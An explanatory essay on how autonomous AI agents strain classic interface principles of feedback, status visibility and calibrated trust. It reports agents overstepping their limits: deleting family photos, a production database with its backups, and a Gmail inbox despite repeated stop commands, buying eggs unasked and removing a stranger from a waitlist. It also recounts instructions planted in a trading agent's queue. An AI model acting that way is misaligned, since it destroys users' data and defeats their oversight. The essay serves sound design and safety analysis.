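# How autonomous AI agents affect user feedback, status visibility and appropriate trust

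## What do feedback, evaluation and status visibility mean?

In interface design, feedback is the information a user gets about what an action has done. Status visibility is how well a user can tell what a system has done, is doing and will do next. Both terms belong to human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and designers have judged interfaces by them since the 1980s. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps on a person's behalf, make both harder to provide. An agent may work for minutes or hours while the person who started it does something else. When the work is finished, that person has to find out what happened, whether the result is right, and how far to trust the agent next time.

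Researchers developed the older ideas for a user who sat at the machine and did the work themselves. To see how the ideas fit together, suppose someone wants to tidy a computer desktop that holds more than 180 stray items (screenshots, photographs, half-finished drafts, old downloads).

### The cycle of action and its two gulfs

In *Cognitive Engineering*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1986) described the use of any device as a loop in which a person forms a goal, acts, perceives the result, interprets it and compares it with the goal. His full version has seven stages because he divided acting into forming an intention, specifying a sequence of actions and executing it.

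Tidying a desktop by hand goes through all of them. The owner's goal is a clean desktop. She intends to put the screenshots in their own folder, plans the action sequence "make a folder, pick up this file, drop it there", and executes it by moving her hand. She then sees the icon vanish from one place and appear in another. She interprets this to mean that the file has moved and still exists, and she sees that the desktop is one item closer to clean. The loop takes a second or two, and she repeats it with the next file.

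Two gaps make the loop difficult for users. Norman named them the gulf of execution and the gulf of evaluation. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person wants and what the machine accepts as input. The gulf of evaluation is the effort needed to work out the system's state and whether it matches what the person wanted. Both exist because people think of their goals in psychological terms, while machines have physical states. For example, a bather cares about the water's temperature and flow, but an old-fashioned bath has separate hot and cold taps. If each tap has its own spout, it is also hard to tell whether the mixture is right. Designers narrowed the gulfs by inventing the mixing spout and then the single lever. Users can also narrow them by learning.

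Evaluation happens at several levels. In Norman's example, a writer dislikes the look of a printed letter. The intention to "improve the appearance" becomes "use block paragraphs", which becomes replacing one formatting code with another throughout the file. The writer must then reformat and print the letter to see the effect. Each intention needs its own check, because every code may be correct and the letter still ugly. Similarly, a desktop user can put a file exactly where they meant to, but in a folder scheme that turns out to be useless.

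Delayed feedback makes it harder to tell which action caused a result, as Norman's own refrigerator shows. It had two controls, one labelled for the freezer and one for fresh food, and a plate with instructions to allow 24 hours after any change. Either control could alter both temperatures. Someone who adjusts both knobs on Monday and finds soft ice cream on Tuesday cannot tell which knob caused it, and may no longer remember how she turned them. Norman thought a plain description of which control did what would have made the task much easier. The description would not shorten the 24-hour wait, but it would give the owner a conceptual model, an idea of how the refrigerator works, to help her interpret the late feedback.

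The seven stages are an approximation, as Norman said, and he had used four in earlier talks. People skip stages, repeat them and take them out of order. For example, an operator who monitors an industrial process often starts with evaluation, diagnosing the fault behind an alarm before forming a goal.

### Visibility of system status

A shorter rule serves much the same purpose in everyday design. In *Ten Usability Heuristics*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen put visibility of system status first on his list of heuristics, or rules of thumb. People should be able to tell at any moment what the system is doing, and designers should make this possible through "appropriate feedback within reasonable time." Nielsen (2023), in *The 10 Usability Heuristics Reimagined*, traced the list to one he wrote with Rolf Molich in 1990 and revised in 1994 after a factor analysis of design projects,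 a statistical search for the few principles behind many separate observations. He has not changed the list since.

"Appropriate" and "reasonable" are open to interpretation. For "appropriate", Nielsen (2025), in *The 10 Usability Heuristics in Cartoons*, advised matching the feedback to the importance of the action. A button should light up when clicked, a slow process should show a progress bar with a time estimate, and a destructive operation should require a prominent confirmation. On the desktop, that means a subtle cue when a file changes folders and a much more noticeable one before anything is permanently deleted.

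*Time Scales of UX* (Nielsen, 2024) restates three numerical limits for "reasonable time", each of which protects a different aspect of the user's experience.

- **0.1 second** protects the feeling of having caused the result. The letter A appears on the screen and the typist feels that she put it there.
- **1 second** protects the flow of thought. The user notices the delay, and senses that the computer produced the outcome, but still feels free to explore.
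- **10 seconds** is about as long as people can keep their attention on the goal and hold in short-term memory what they were doing. After that their minds wander, and they have to reorient themselves when the computer responds.

The limits also determine how much feedback a designer should give the user. *Response Times* (2017) reproduces Nielsen's 1993 wording, which says that a response within 0.1 second needs no feedback except the result. The course notes *Week 4* use the same wording for delays longer than 10 seconds, when people want to do other things and should be told when the computer is likely to finish, especially if waits vary a lot. So the dragged icon should follow the pointer with no visible lag, the new folder should open within a second, and a large batch of videos that takes a minute to copy should have a progress bar.

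These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Forch, Franke, Rauh and Krems found in 2017 that the shortest delay people notice when using a mouse ranges from 34 to 137 milliseconds, with a mean of 65, according to Web Performance Calendar. The 0.1-second limit falls within that range, but many people notice shorter delays.

The limits also don't predict how people will judge what a slow system produces. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes an experiment in which Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov gave 240 participants a chatbot for ordinary knowledge work and set it to begin answering after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer. Many took the pause as a sign of deliberation, although the long waits made some frustrated or doubtful about reliability. People treated the pause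 as feedback even though the researchers had chosen its length, which therefore carried no information about how carefully the system had worked. Users with little other information will interpret whatever the system shows them, including a silence.

### From answering to acting

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a user's goal by taking several actions with tools, files, websites or accounts. Vendors use the word more loosely. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) reviews 102 products marketed as agents and notes how much the definitions vary, including the line between an agent and a chatbot. However, it describes a common mechanism for agents that operate other software. The agent reads the screen with a vision model, a language model generates a command that serves the user's objective, and a controller executes the command by simulating human input. The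 agent repeats these steps in a loop.

An agent asked to organize a computer desktop can move the files itself, whereas a chatbot that only answers can only suggest how to do it. The chatbot might propose five sensible folders and a rule for each, but the owner would have to move every file herself, so she would check the advice as she followed it.

Cowork, which the AI company Anthropic released in January 2026, is a convenient example because tidying files is one of its advertised uses. The user gives Claude, Anthropic's AI model, access to read, edit and create files in a folder. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) likens the experience to "leaving messages for a coworker". Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reported that the company described it as a move from conversation to delegation. Anthropic's *Cowork, a research preview* recommends ordinary chat for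 people who want to stay hands-on throughout. Here, a run is one stretch of agent work, from the user's instruction to the agent's finish, failure or request for help. Autonomy is how much an agent does between one point where a person is involved and the next.

The desktop with more than 180 items is an example from Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop*, which invites the user to grant access "and walk away". In the sample request, the user asks Claude to evaluate the scattered files and organize them by content. Progress updates appear during the run, and a grey dot in the sidebar shows a user busy elsewhere that the task needs attention. A final summary lists 19 screenshots, 53 photos, 18 videos, 24 documents and 75 project folders, sorted into five new folders.

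| Stage | Tidying by hand | Asking an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Form a goal | At the start, then refined file by file | At the start, in the instruction |
| Act | The owner moves each item | The owner writes a request; the agent chooses and makes the moves |
| Perceive | She sees each icon move as she drops it | She sees updates if she watches, otherwise a summary and a changed desktop |
| Interpret | She knows which file she moved and why | She infers the agent's sorting rule from folder names and counts |
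| Compare with the goal | After each move, and again at the end | Usually once, for everything together |

The agent runs its own cycle within the user's. It checks the state of the files, issues a command and checks again, perhaps hundreds of times before the user completes one cycle. Her gulf of execution has shrunk because she only has to write a sentence or two of plain English, but her gulf of evaluation has grown because she now has to judge a whole batch of moves she did not make. The summary helps in part by showing that 24 items went into Documents, but she still has to find out whether they belong there.

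It also lists changes she did not ask for. The agent removed three empty junk files and four empty folders, and merged backup folders into Documents. Each change is an unstated decision, a choice the agent made because the instruction left it open. Most people would probably welcome the first two. The merge is more doubtful, since some people keep backups separate on purpose. If she had organized the files by hand, she could hardly have merged the backups without knowing it.

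### Trust and reliance

Whether she checks the folders depends partly on trust, which John Lee and Katrina See defined in research on automation as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve her goal in a situation where it might fail her. Reliance is acting on that trust by using the agent's work without redoing it or checking it in full. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand.

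An agent may sort photographs almost perfectly but handle tax papers badly, so one general level of trust would be wrong for both. Its owner over-relies on it if she accepts a misfiled tax return, and under-relies on it if she sorts the photographs again by hand. To avoid both errors, she needs evidence about each kind of work, and she often has little when she starts. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, on simple tasks. The participants generally succeeded and were impressed, but one recurring problem was that the agents acted as though users already trusted them, without first establishing credibility.

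### What the classic principles take for granted

The principles assume that the user is present. A 10-second limit on attention makes sense for someone who is waiting. Nielsen (2025) wrote in *Slow AI* that taking turns with a computer requires responses in under 10 seconds, but tools such as Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, often need 10 minutes or more. He described returning to a finished research task after a day of other work and struggling to remember what he had wanted from it. In terms of the cycle, he could see the result but had largely forgotten his goal, so he had little to compare the result with.

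They also assume that the user caused the change. The 0.1-second limit exists to preserve the user's feeling of having caused it. The owner who delegates her desktop caused the run, but she did not choose to put a particular contract under Documents, so she can't find it by remembering where she put it.

Users are supposed to see the effect of an action at once. In *The Receding User*, an essay on interface history, Dubowsky (2026) argued that from Ivan Sutherland's drawing program Sketchpad in 1963 onwards, designers kept shortening the distance between an intention and its visible consequence. AI systems that work for half an hour have brought that distance back, because users must wait to see the result. This history is a little too neat, since people have always had to wait for some computing jobs, but it describes what users of personal computers came to expect.

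Both authors recognized exceptions. Norman gave his refrigerator as an example, and in the same chapter he warned that "overautomation" could turn the user into a passive observer. He returned to the subject in a 1990 essay on automation. An August 2026 comparison of five sets of design principles, published on Nielsen's website UX Tigers, found that the meaning of user control has also changed. In 1986 it meant control over a tool, but by 2019 it meant supervising a system that acts for the user, with ways to dismiss, override and correct it.

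The remaining assumption, that the user can connect a change to a single action, may be the hardest to restore. A highlighted button reflects one click, but tidying a desktop takes an agent many commands, and a bad one looks much like the rest. In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Cowork to organize his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. By his account, recorded in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, it deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. A person who drags a folder to the Trash sees it go and can drag it back, but the agent had used a terminal command that bypasses the Trash, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, and standard recovery tools failed. In a message quoted by Futurism, the agent attributed the loss to one command in a script, aimed at a folder that was supposed to be empty. Apple's support staff later helped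 Davidov get the photographs back through iCloud.

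## What changes when the agent acts while the user is away?

Davidov could not see which files Cowork was removing from his wife's desktop, so he learned of the mistake only after the photographs were gone. The longer a user stays away, the more an agent can do before anyone checks, and the jobs people can hand over have quickly grown larger.

### How much work fits into a run

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures that size by what it calls the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time them. They then give an agent six attempts at each task and fit an S-shaped curve that predicts its chance of success from the time the people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve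 predicts a 50% chance of success.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, and would grow tenfold in a year at that rate.

These are hours of human work, though people often mistake them for the agent's running time. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. An agent five times as fast would need about five and a half hours for a task that takes a skilled person more than three working days. Someone who starts a run before lunch and spends the afternoon in meetings could come back to half a week of work that she has not seen.

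The user could also come back to a failure, since an agent fails about half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. METR tested an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with a two-hour task may have no way of knowing which group it belongs to.

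For this reason, a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper, writing for METR (2026), warned against assuming that people can delegate any task shorter than the horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially if the result is hard to check. The contributor also doubted that an agent needing half as many interventions would halve the human work, because the remaining failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

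The figures also apply much better to software work than to office errands. The METR author put horizons for tasks done by looking at a screen and clicking at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. That ratio comes from older models. If it still held, 27 hours of programming would correspond to about 16 to 40 minutes of clicking. Reliability also varies within a single workplace. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

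### One late result for many actions

When an agent acts while the user is away, it may build on an early mistake before she can correct it. For example, an agent sorting the files on her desktop might assume, three minutes in, that every file with "scan" in its name is a photograph. If she were watching, she could correct it in a sentence. When she returns an hour later, it has moved forty scanned letters into Photos, renamed them by date and deleted the ones that looked like duplicates. To undo this, she has to work out the rule it followed, then reverse three operations in the correct order.

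A coding agent's error can spread to many applications. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding agent Lovable reversed the logic of an authentication check, which decides who may enter an application, so that it let in the people it should have blocked. Nothing in the process of building and publishing caught the flaw, and more than 170 applications went out with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

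Combining many actions into one result also makes the work harder to review, even if the result arrives instantly. In *The Receding User*, Dubowsky noted that older programs mostly returned computed values, which people could check for correctness, whereas AI systems return documents, code and images that someone has to read. The usual interface lists the changes, with buttons to accept or reject each one. He thought this was adequate for a couple of rounds of agent work but hopeless after half an hour: "You cannot review one hundred things."

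That claim is too strong, as copy editors and auditors know. But reviewing a hundred things uses up some of the time the user hoped to save. The desktop summary in Anthropic's example accounts for 189 items. At five seconds each, checking them all would take about 16 minutes, not counting the files inside the 75 project folders. A user who wants to be sure of every item might as well have done much of the sorting herself. If she checks only ten, she will probably catch a sorting rule that went wrong everywhere but miss a single misplaced contract.

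The summary also groups the changes by outcome, so it doesn't show the order in which the agent made them or why. If a contract is missing, the agent may have moved it, merged its folder into another, or deleted it as a duplicate, and the user would have to look in a different place in each case.

### Decisions the instruction left open

Instructions cannot settle every question in advance. A person doing the work herself discovers the open questions as she reaches them. For example, she may not know whether she wants invoices filed with the client's project or with her tax papers until she comes to the first one. An agent working while she is away reaches the same question, and unless it stops to ask, it decides without telling her.

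Many of these decisions fall within the request, as this one does, but others go beyond it. A journalist asked Operator, the OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs near his home, and it bought a dozen on Instacart for about $31 and charged his card. He hadn't said whether it could buy anything. Wang and colleagues classify the purchase as a boundary violation, their term for an agent crossing the limits of what the user understood they had delegated. They point out that an agent that could only report would have answered the same request with a list.

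Because the definition depends on what the user understands, the boundary is hard for designers to locate in advance. A customer who asks for cheap eggs may want to know the price or may want the agent to buy them. If she is watching, she can spot a misunderstanding when the agent opens the checkout page and easily correct it. If she is away, she finds out after the agent has bought the eggs. When a decision is less conspicuous, the user may never realize that there was a choice. For example, someone who finds her backup folders inside Documents might assume that she put them there.

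Some decisions also affect people who get no feedback. Wang and colleagues describe another incident, in which an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a different member from a waitlist while testing what it could do. That member had never dealt with the agent or its user. When the user asked the agent to undo the change, it could not restore the member's place.

### Results that arrive out of date

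The user's wishes and the things the agent is working on can both change during a run. *The Agent Finished Into an Empty Room*, an essay about background tasks, describes someone who asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. Ninety seconds later, she has moved the trip to the following month, but the agent still returns the correct fare for Tuesday. She can ignore the fare if the agent only reports it. If the agent acts on it, however, it may overwrite whatever she has done since, and she will have trouble working out why her calendar changed.

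The essay attributes the problem to software that assumes nothing has changed between the request and the delivery of the result, and it proposes checking that assumption. When the task starts, the system records whatever the request depended on, such as the open document, the conversation and the dates. It reduces this record to a hash, a short code that changes if the underlying data change. When the result is ready, the system computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, it can apply the result. If they differ, it has to judge whether the difference matters, and then apply the result, offer it as information, or discard it and tell the user why. In doubtful cases, it should offer the result without changing anything.

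While the agent sorts the files on the desktop, the owner might move a contract into a new folder for tomorrow's meeting. The agent's plan, based on a listing made ten minutes earlier, would still send the contract to Documents. If the agent checked the file's location just before moving it, it would find that the contract was no longer where the listing showed it. The agent could then leave the contract alone and sort everything else.

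This kind of check catches only changes that the software has recorded. The hash doesn't change when the owner has second thoughts or an airline raises a fare. The check is also designed for an agent that delivers its work all at once. An agent that moves files throughout the run delivers work hundreds of times, so it would need to repeat the check before each important step.

The essay claims, without offering data, that the danger is greatest between 30 seconds and five minutes, when users have stopped waiting but do not yet think of the task as something to come back to. Users may well expect the result of a long run to appear later in a sort of inbox, but it can still be out of date when they read it, because a run of several hours leaves more time for things to change.

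### What automation research had already found

People were handing work to machines long before language models. In a 1990 paper on automation, Norman argued that the problems people blamed on too much automation came from poor feedback. One of his cases was a Boeing 747 that lost power in its outer right engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further, and the aircraft then rolled and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Until shortly before the fall, the crew had little sign of how much the autopilot was compensating.

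Norman asked his readers to imagine one captain who switches on the autopilot and another who hands the controls to a first officer. To the captains, both have automated the flying. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further to one side would mention it, and the captain would start to wonder whether an engine was failing. Since both captains had delegated the same amount, Norman concluded that delegation could not be the problem. The problem was that the autopilot could take over the flying but couldn't report that something odd was developing. He thought the remedy was continual, unobtrusive feedback like the kind people give one another as they work.

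His argument carries over well to agents, because they are also good at compensating for problems. An agent that cannot open a file may try a second program, write a script, or change the file's permissions. Each step keeps the job moving but could also be a sign that something is wrong. A user who sees only the finished job won't know about any of these steps. But the argument depends on there being enough time to respond. The autopilot's difficulty grew over minutes, long enough for a colleague's remark to be useful.

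The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge was less hopeful about the person who receives the feedback. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial process control, she observed that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must also watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both. Their skills fade from lack of practice, so they are least capable when they have to handle the hardest problems. Their attention fades too. Bainbridge cited wartime and post-war research which found that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it.

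She also thought it was hard to check a machine that decides faster than a person or uses more information. The operator cannot follow its decisions and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Users can have the same problem when they scroll through an agent's long list of completed steps.

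Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how attentive, competent airline pilots in the 1990s could still lose track of what their aircraft were doing when computers managed most of the journey. They used the term "automation surprise" for cases where the automation did something the crew did not expect, or failed to do something they did expect. Many surprises involved modes, which are settings that change what a control or number means. The flight computer could change mode without a command from the pilots, for instance on reaching a target altitude, and a few letters on a panel might be the only sign. Pilots often found out from the behaviour of the aircraft, much as the owner of the desktop finds out when she looks for her contract.

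Sarter and Woods concluded that automation is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an immediately preceding command, they have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. An unattended agent is designed to act without immediate commands, and most of its users don't fully understand how it works. Designers can do the most about the weak feedback.

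### Where the comparison with pilots fails

Dubowsky proposed that agents should have something like a cockpit, modeled on the displays that air traffic control rooms and power plants provide for people who cannot touch what they operate. But those people are in the room with the displays. A pilot sits facing the instruments and a plant operator is paid to sit at the panel for a shift, while a user who delegates desktop work to an agent may have left to make dinner. Two of Dubowsky's simpler examples come closer to that user's situation. These are the logs that Unix computers keep for an administrator to read later and the spreadsheet that stays correct without supervision.

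Training is the other large difference. Wang and colleagues note that the earlier research concerned trained operators of automation with fixed functions, whereas ordinary users now delegate open-ended tasks in everyday language. A pilot practises failures in a simulator and studies a finite set of modes, and the flight computer does the same thing in a given mode every time. An agent might interpret "tidy this up" in more ways than any manual could list, and its interpretation may differ from one run to the next. Bainbridge's remedies included simulator training and regular practice at manual control, which an airline can require of its staff but a software company can hardly require of its users.

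Ordinary users also have less reason to watch. One case collected by Wang and colleagues concerns someone between the two groups, an untrained person with a duty to pay attention. A Tesla driver had used the Autopilot system regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last journey, in 2016, the system was on for 37 of 41 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. The car gave seven visual and six audible warnings before it drove under a lorry crossing the highway. The system had worked well for so long that he had learned not to supervise it. The case is an example of Bainbridge's irony in an ordinary car, and the warnings he received suggest that more feedback would not be sufficient.

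Existing explanations of how supervision fails still apply when the user is away. Machines mask problems by compensating for them, people stop watching things that usually work, and users are surprised when a machine changes its behaviour without a command. The remedies apply less well because most are designed for a professional at a console.

### What the incident records contain

Wang and colleagues studied what these failures look like now, using reports of public incidents. In June 2026 they copied two collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each one against its source reports and excluded 255: 135 involved no real agent, 52 involved no actual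 failure, and in 68 the failure did not arise between an agent and people. That left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

Two of the researchers then described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped the descriptions into types. After more than 16 rounds of revision, they had 12 failure modes, and one incident could involve several. To test the categories, the two coded 139 incidents separately and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy.

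They coded an incident as low autonomy if the user took part each time the agent contributed, and as high autonomy if the agent made decisions and acted on them while the user only delegated, approved or observed. They coded 453 incidents as low and 242 as high.

| Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Unclear provenance (users cannot tell where information came from) | 224 | 184 | 40 |
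| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Behaviour drifts over repeated use | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |
| Delegated authority spreads beyond its purpose | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Intervention or handoff fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |
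| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 19 |

The row for timely intervention counts incidents in which someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop the action before it took effect. These make up 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%) and 6 of the 453 low-autonomy ones (about 1%). The difference is probably because an agent's bad command takes effect as soon as it runs, while a chatbot's bad advice does nothing until a person follows it, which usually leaves time to reconsider.

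However, the counts cover reported incidents, so they don't measure how often failures happen. Journalists, writing mostly in English, cover well-known products and dramatic losses, such as a deleted database, more readily than a misfiled invoice. A company that catches an agent's mistake internally has little reason to announce it. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from how much the counts differ in size, though they remark that the direction of this difference fits their explanation.

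All 152 undetected failures were eventually noticed, since otherwise they could not have entered a database. Errors that nobody ever noticed are missing, and unattended agents may produce more of those than of any other kind. The lower share of undetected failures at high autonomy, 16% against 25%, is therefore not reassuring. The 38 cases of limited visibility could also be an undercount, because reporters seldom record what was on the user's screen.

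The incident study has other limits. The researchers' definition of an agent includes Amazon's Alexa and chatbots that only talk, so the high-autonomy incidents are the most relevant to unattended runs. But that group combines users who approved a plan beforehand, and so had a chance to object, with users who saw only a summary afterwards. Most of its incidents are also recent, which makes the effect of autonomy hard to separate from ten years of change in the products. The search also missed some cases. When the researchers screened 280 of the records they had passed over, they found 23 more that qualified, which suggests about 230 among all the records passed over, though all 23 fitted the existing categories.

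Every failure mode appeared at both levels of autonomy, and Wang and colleagues argue that greater autonomy changes the form a failure takes more than its type. Their main claim is that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how someone has set up the agent as well as on the model. The eggs are a good example. The claim is plausible, but a collection of incidents cannot test it, because no two incidents involve the same model and task with different setups. The researchers suggest that evaluators make this comparison in an experiment.

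### Seeing, stopping and undoing

Three of the incidents suggest that seeing everything would not be enough to keep a user safe, because each went wrong at a different point.

In the case of the family photographs, Davidov could not see which folder the agent was about to delete. If the interface had shown him the folder's name and asked, he would presumably have said no. Wang and colleagues class this as an incident of limited visibility, and of the three cases it is the one that Norman's remedy fits best. Even here, the feedback would have had to come before the command ran, because an accurate log entry reading "deleted folder" and giving the name would only have told him what he had lost.

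In the second case, the agent acted too quickly for feedback to work. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor was doing a routine job for the company PocketOS in a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. The agent used an access token for Railway, the service that hosted the company's systems. Someone had issued the token for managing domain names, and it was not apparent that it could also be used to destroy live data. In about nine seconds, the agent used it to delete the production database, which the business ran on, and every volume-level backup. Afterwards the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given."

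The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. To stop it, even an attentive user would have had to notice the command among many others, realize that the token reached the live system, and find a way to halt the agent in that time. A user in another room would have had even less time to react. Replit's coding agent had deleted another company's production database the year before, despite an order to change nothing. In either case, a clearer display of the agent's activity would only have recorded the deletion. To prevent the PocketOS deletion, somebody would have had to act earlier, by narrowing what the token allowed or by adding a pause before the command.

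In the third case, events unfolded slowly enough for the user to watch, and she had the expertise to understand them. A director of alignment at Meta, whose field is making AI systems do what people intend, saw an agent built on the OpenClaw software begin deleting her Gmail inbox in bulk. She told it to stop several times, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. By the time she got to her computer and ended the process, more than 200 emails had been permanently deleted.

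She had prompt feedback, interpreted it correctly and knew what she wanted, so her gulf of evaluation was about as narrow as it could be. But she had no command that worked from where she was. Her messages went to the agent as further instructions, whereas ending the process shut down the program that was running it. Wang and colleagues found that in other cases, too, people who regained control usually did so from outside the interface they had used to give the order. At an Australian telecommunications company, a bot that managed faults kept sending technicians out in error while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it could not call back those already on the road.

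The opposite can also happen, when there is time to stop an agent but nobody notices. An attacker got into the dashboard of an agent that traded cryptocurrency and planted instructions to move funds. The instructions sat in a queue that no one checked until 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet. An alert about the pending transfer might have prevented the loss. In the PocketOS case an alert would have come too late, and in the inbox case it would have been unnecessary.

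Whether a user can undo an agent's action depends less on the interface than on what data survives. When Google's Antigravity agent tried to clear one project's cache, it deleted an entire drive partition. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. The Davidovs were luckier, because iCloud held copies that Cowork's command had not destroyed. PocketOS also had backups, but the token that gave access to its database gave access to the backups too.

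## What should an agent show about its state?

When the owner of the desktop comes back from making dinner, she first wants to know whether the agent is still working. It may be running, waiting for something that doesn't need her help (such as a large download), or blocked until she answers a question. It may also have finished or failed. Sometimes nobody can tell which, for example because the laptop went to sleep in the middle of a command. The screen can look equally still in most of these cases, but they call for different responses. She can go back to the kitchen if the agent is waiting for a download, but if it is blocked, it won't move the rest of her files until she answers.

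A user needs to know what has changed, what the agent assumed, what it will do next, and whether it needs a decision from them.

### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen in the near future.

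Suppose the agent has again mistaken scanned letters for photographs. The owner perceives the change when she sees that 40 files with "scan" in their names are now in Photos. She understands it when she realizes that the files are letters, and she projects when she works out that the agent will rename them next. A complete log of the moves would give her everything she needs for perception, but she would have to do the understanding and projection herself.

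A user returning to an agent has to work out the situation from scratch in a few seconds while partly distracted, unlike the pilots in much of Endsley's work. An agent's status display therefore has to do more than a cockpit instrument to help her understand the situation and predict what will happen next.

### Why a percentage bar fits poorly

A progress bar shows a fraction, so the software needs the total. When a computer copies 18 videos, it can add up their sizes before it starts. An agent often chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so it can only estimate the total. Suppose it estimates 50 steps and has taken 40, which puts the bar at 80%. It then opens an old archive folder and finds enough loose files for another 150 steps. An accurate bar would drop to 20%, because the agent has now done 40 of 200 steps. A designer could stop the bar from moving backwards, but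 then it would stay at 80% for most of the run.

Even an accurate progress percentage measures only how much work the agent has done, not whether the work is right. An agent that mistakenly puts every scanned letter in Photos still reaches 100%.

A count works better when the total is fixed. Once the agent has listed the items on the desktop, "112 of 189 items moved" is accurate and easy to check, though the last few items may take the longest. Apps that show long tasks on the Windows taskbar supply a list of completed steps and a description of the current one, but no percentage, according to Microsoft's documentation, *Windows.UI.Shell.Tasks namespace*.

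### What the agent and the user have to tell each other

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, give the fullest list of what a display might need to contain. They start from common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that people need in order to communicate, and identify twelve problems in establishing it between a user and an agent. Five concern information the agent has to convey:

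- What can the agent do? ChatGPT, asked to chart a well-known dataset about leaves, plotted simulated data instead. It could browse the web in other circumstances, but not from the command line it was using.
- What is it about to do? An agent that manages storage deletes old files, including project documents the user had meant to review first.
- What is it doing now? An agent planning a holiday emails the user's boss to ask for a raise, because a bigger budget would buy a better trip.
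- Were there side effects? An agent books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal.
- Was the goal achieved? An agent delivers a 100-page literature survey, and the user has to find out whether it missed important papers or invented references.

Three more problems concern what the user must tell the agent: her goal, her preferences, and what to do differently next time. The remaining four affect all communication. The agent has to help the user verify what it does, avoid confusing her with inconsistent behaviour, choose the right level of detail, and decide which past interactions are relevant.

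The level of detail conflicts with almost everything else on the list. In one of their examples, an agent that runs someone's social media accounts reports every draft, schedule change and trend. There are so many reports that the user stops reading them closely and misses one saying the agent has moved a post to the day of a sensitive industry event.

Bansal and colleagues suggest giving more detail about steps the user would find surprising. On the desktop, the owner expects screenshots to go into a folder called Screenshots, so a count is enough. She doesn't expect her backup folders to disappear into Documents, so the agent should mention the merge separately, preferably beforehand. This is a good rule, but the agent has to guess what she expects, and the guess is least reliable for a new user. The researchers drew the twelve problems from their experience of building agents and from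 earlier research. Most of their examples are hypothetical, and they did not test the remedies on users.

### Keeping status at the edge of attention

Even if an agent should say less about ordinary steps, its designer still has to decide where those reports appear. In 1996 Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown proposed calm technology, which moves between the centre and the edge of a person's attention as needed. A washing machine does this unintentionally, since people in the next room barely hear its hum but notice when it stops.

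*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that do side jobs while the user concentrates on something else. A task may run for hours and need only a few seconds of her time, but each time she checks on it can take much longer and distract her from her main work. She has to find the agent's window, read old messages to work out where things stand, and write out what she wants to change.

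The design gives the user three ways to interact with the same task. She can delegate by stating or revising a goal in words, adjust by using a control such as a pause button, or check by reading the state without giving an instruction. The agent can also ask for her attention, and she then responds in one of these three ways.

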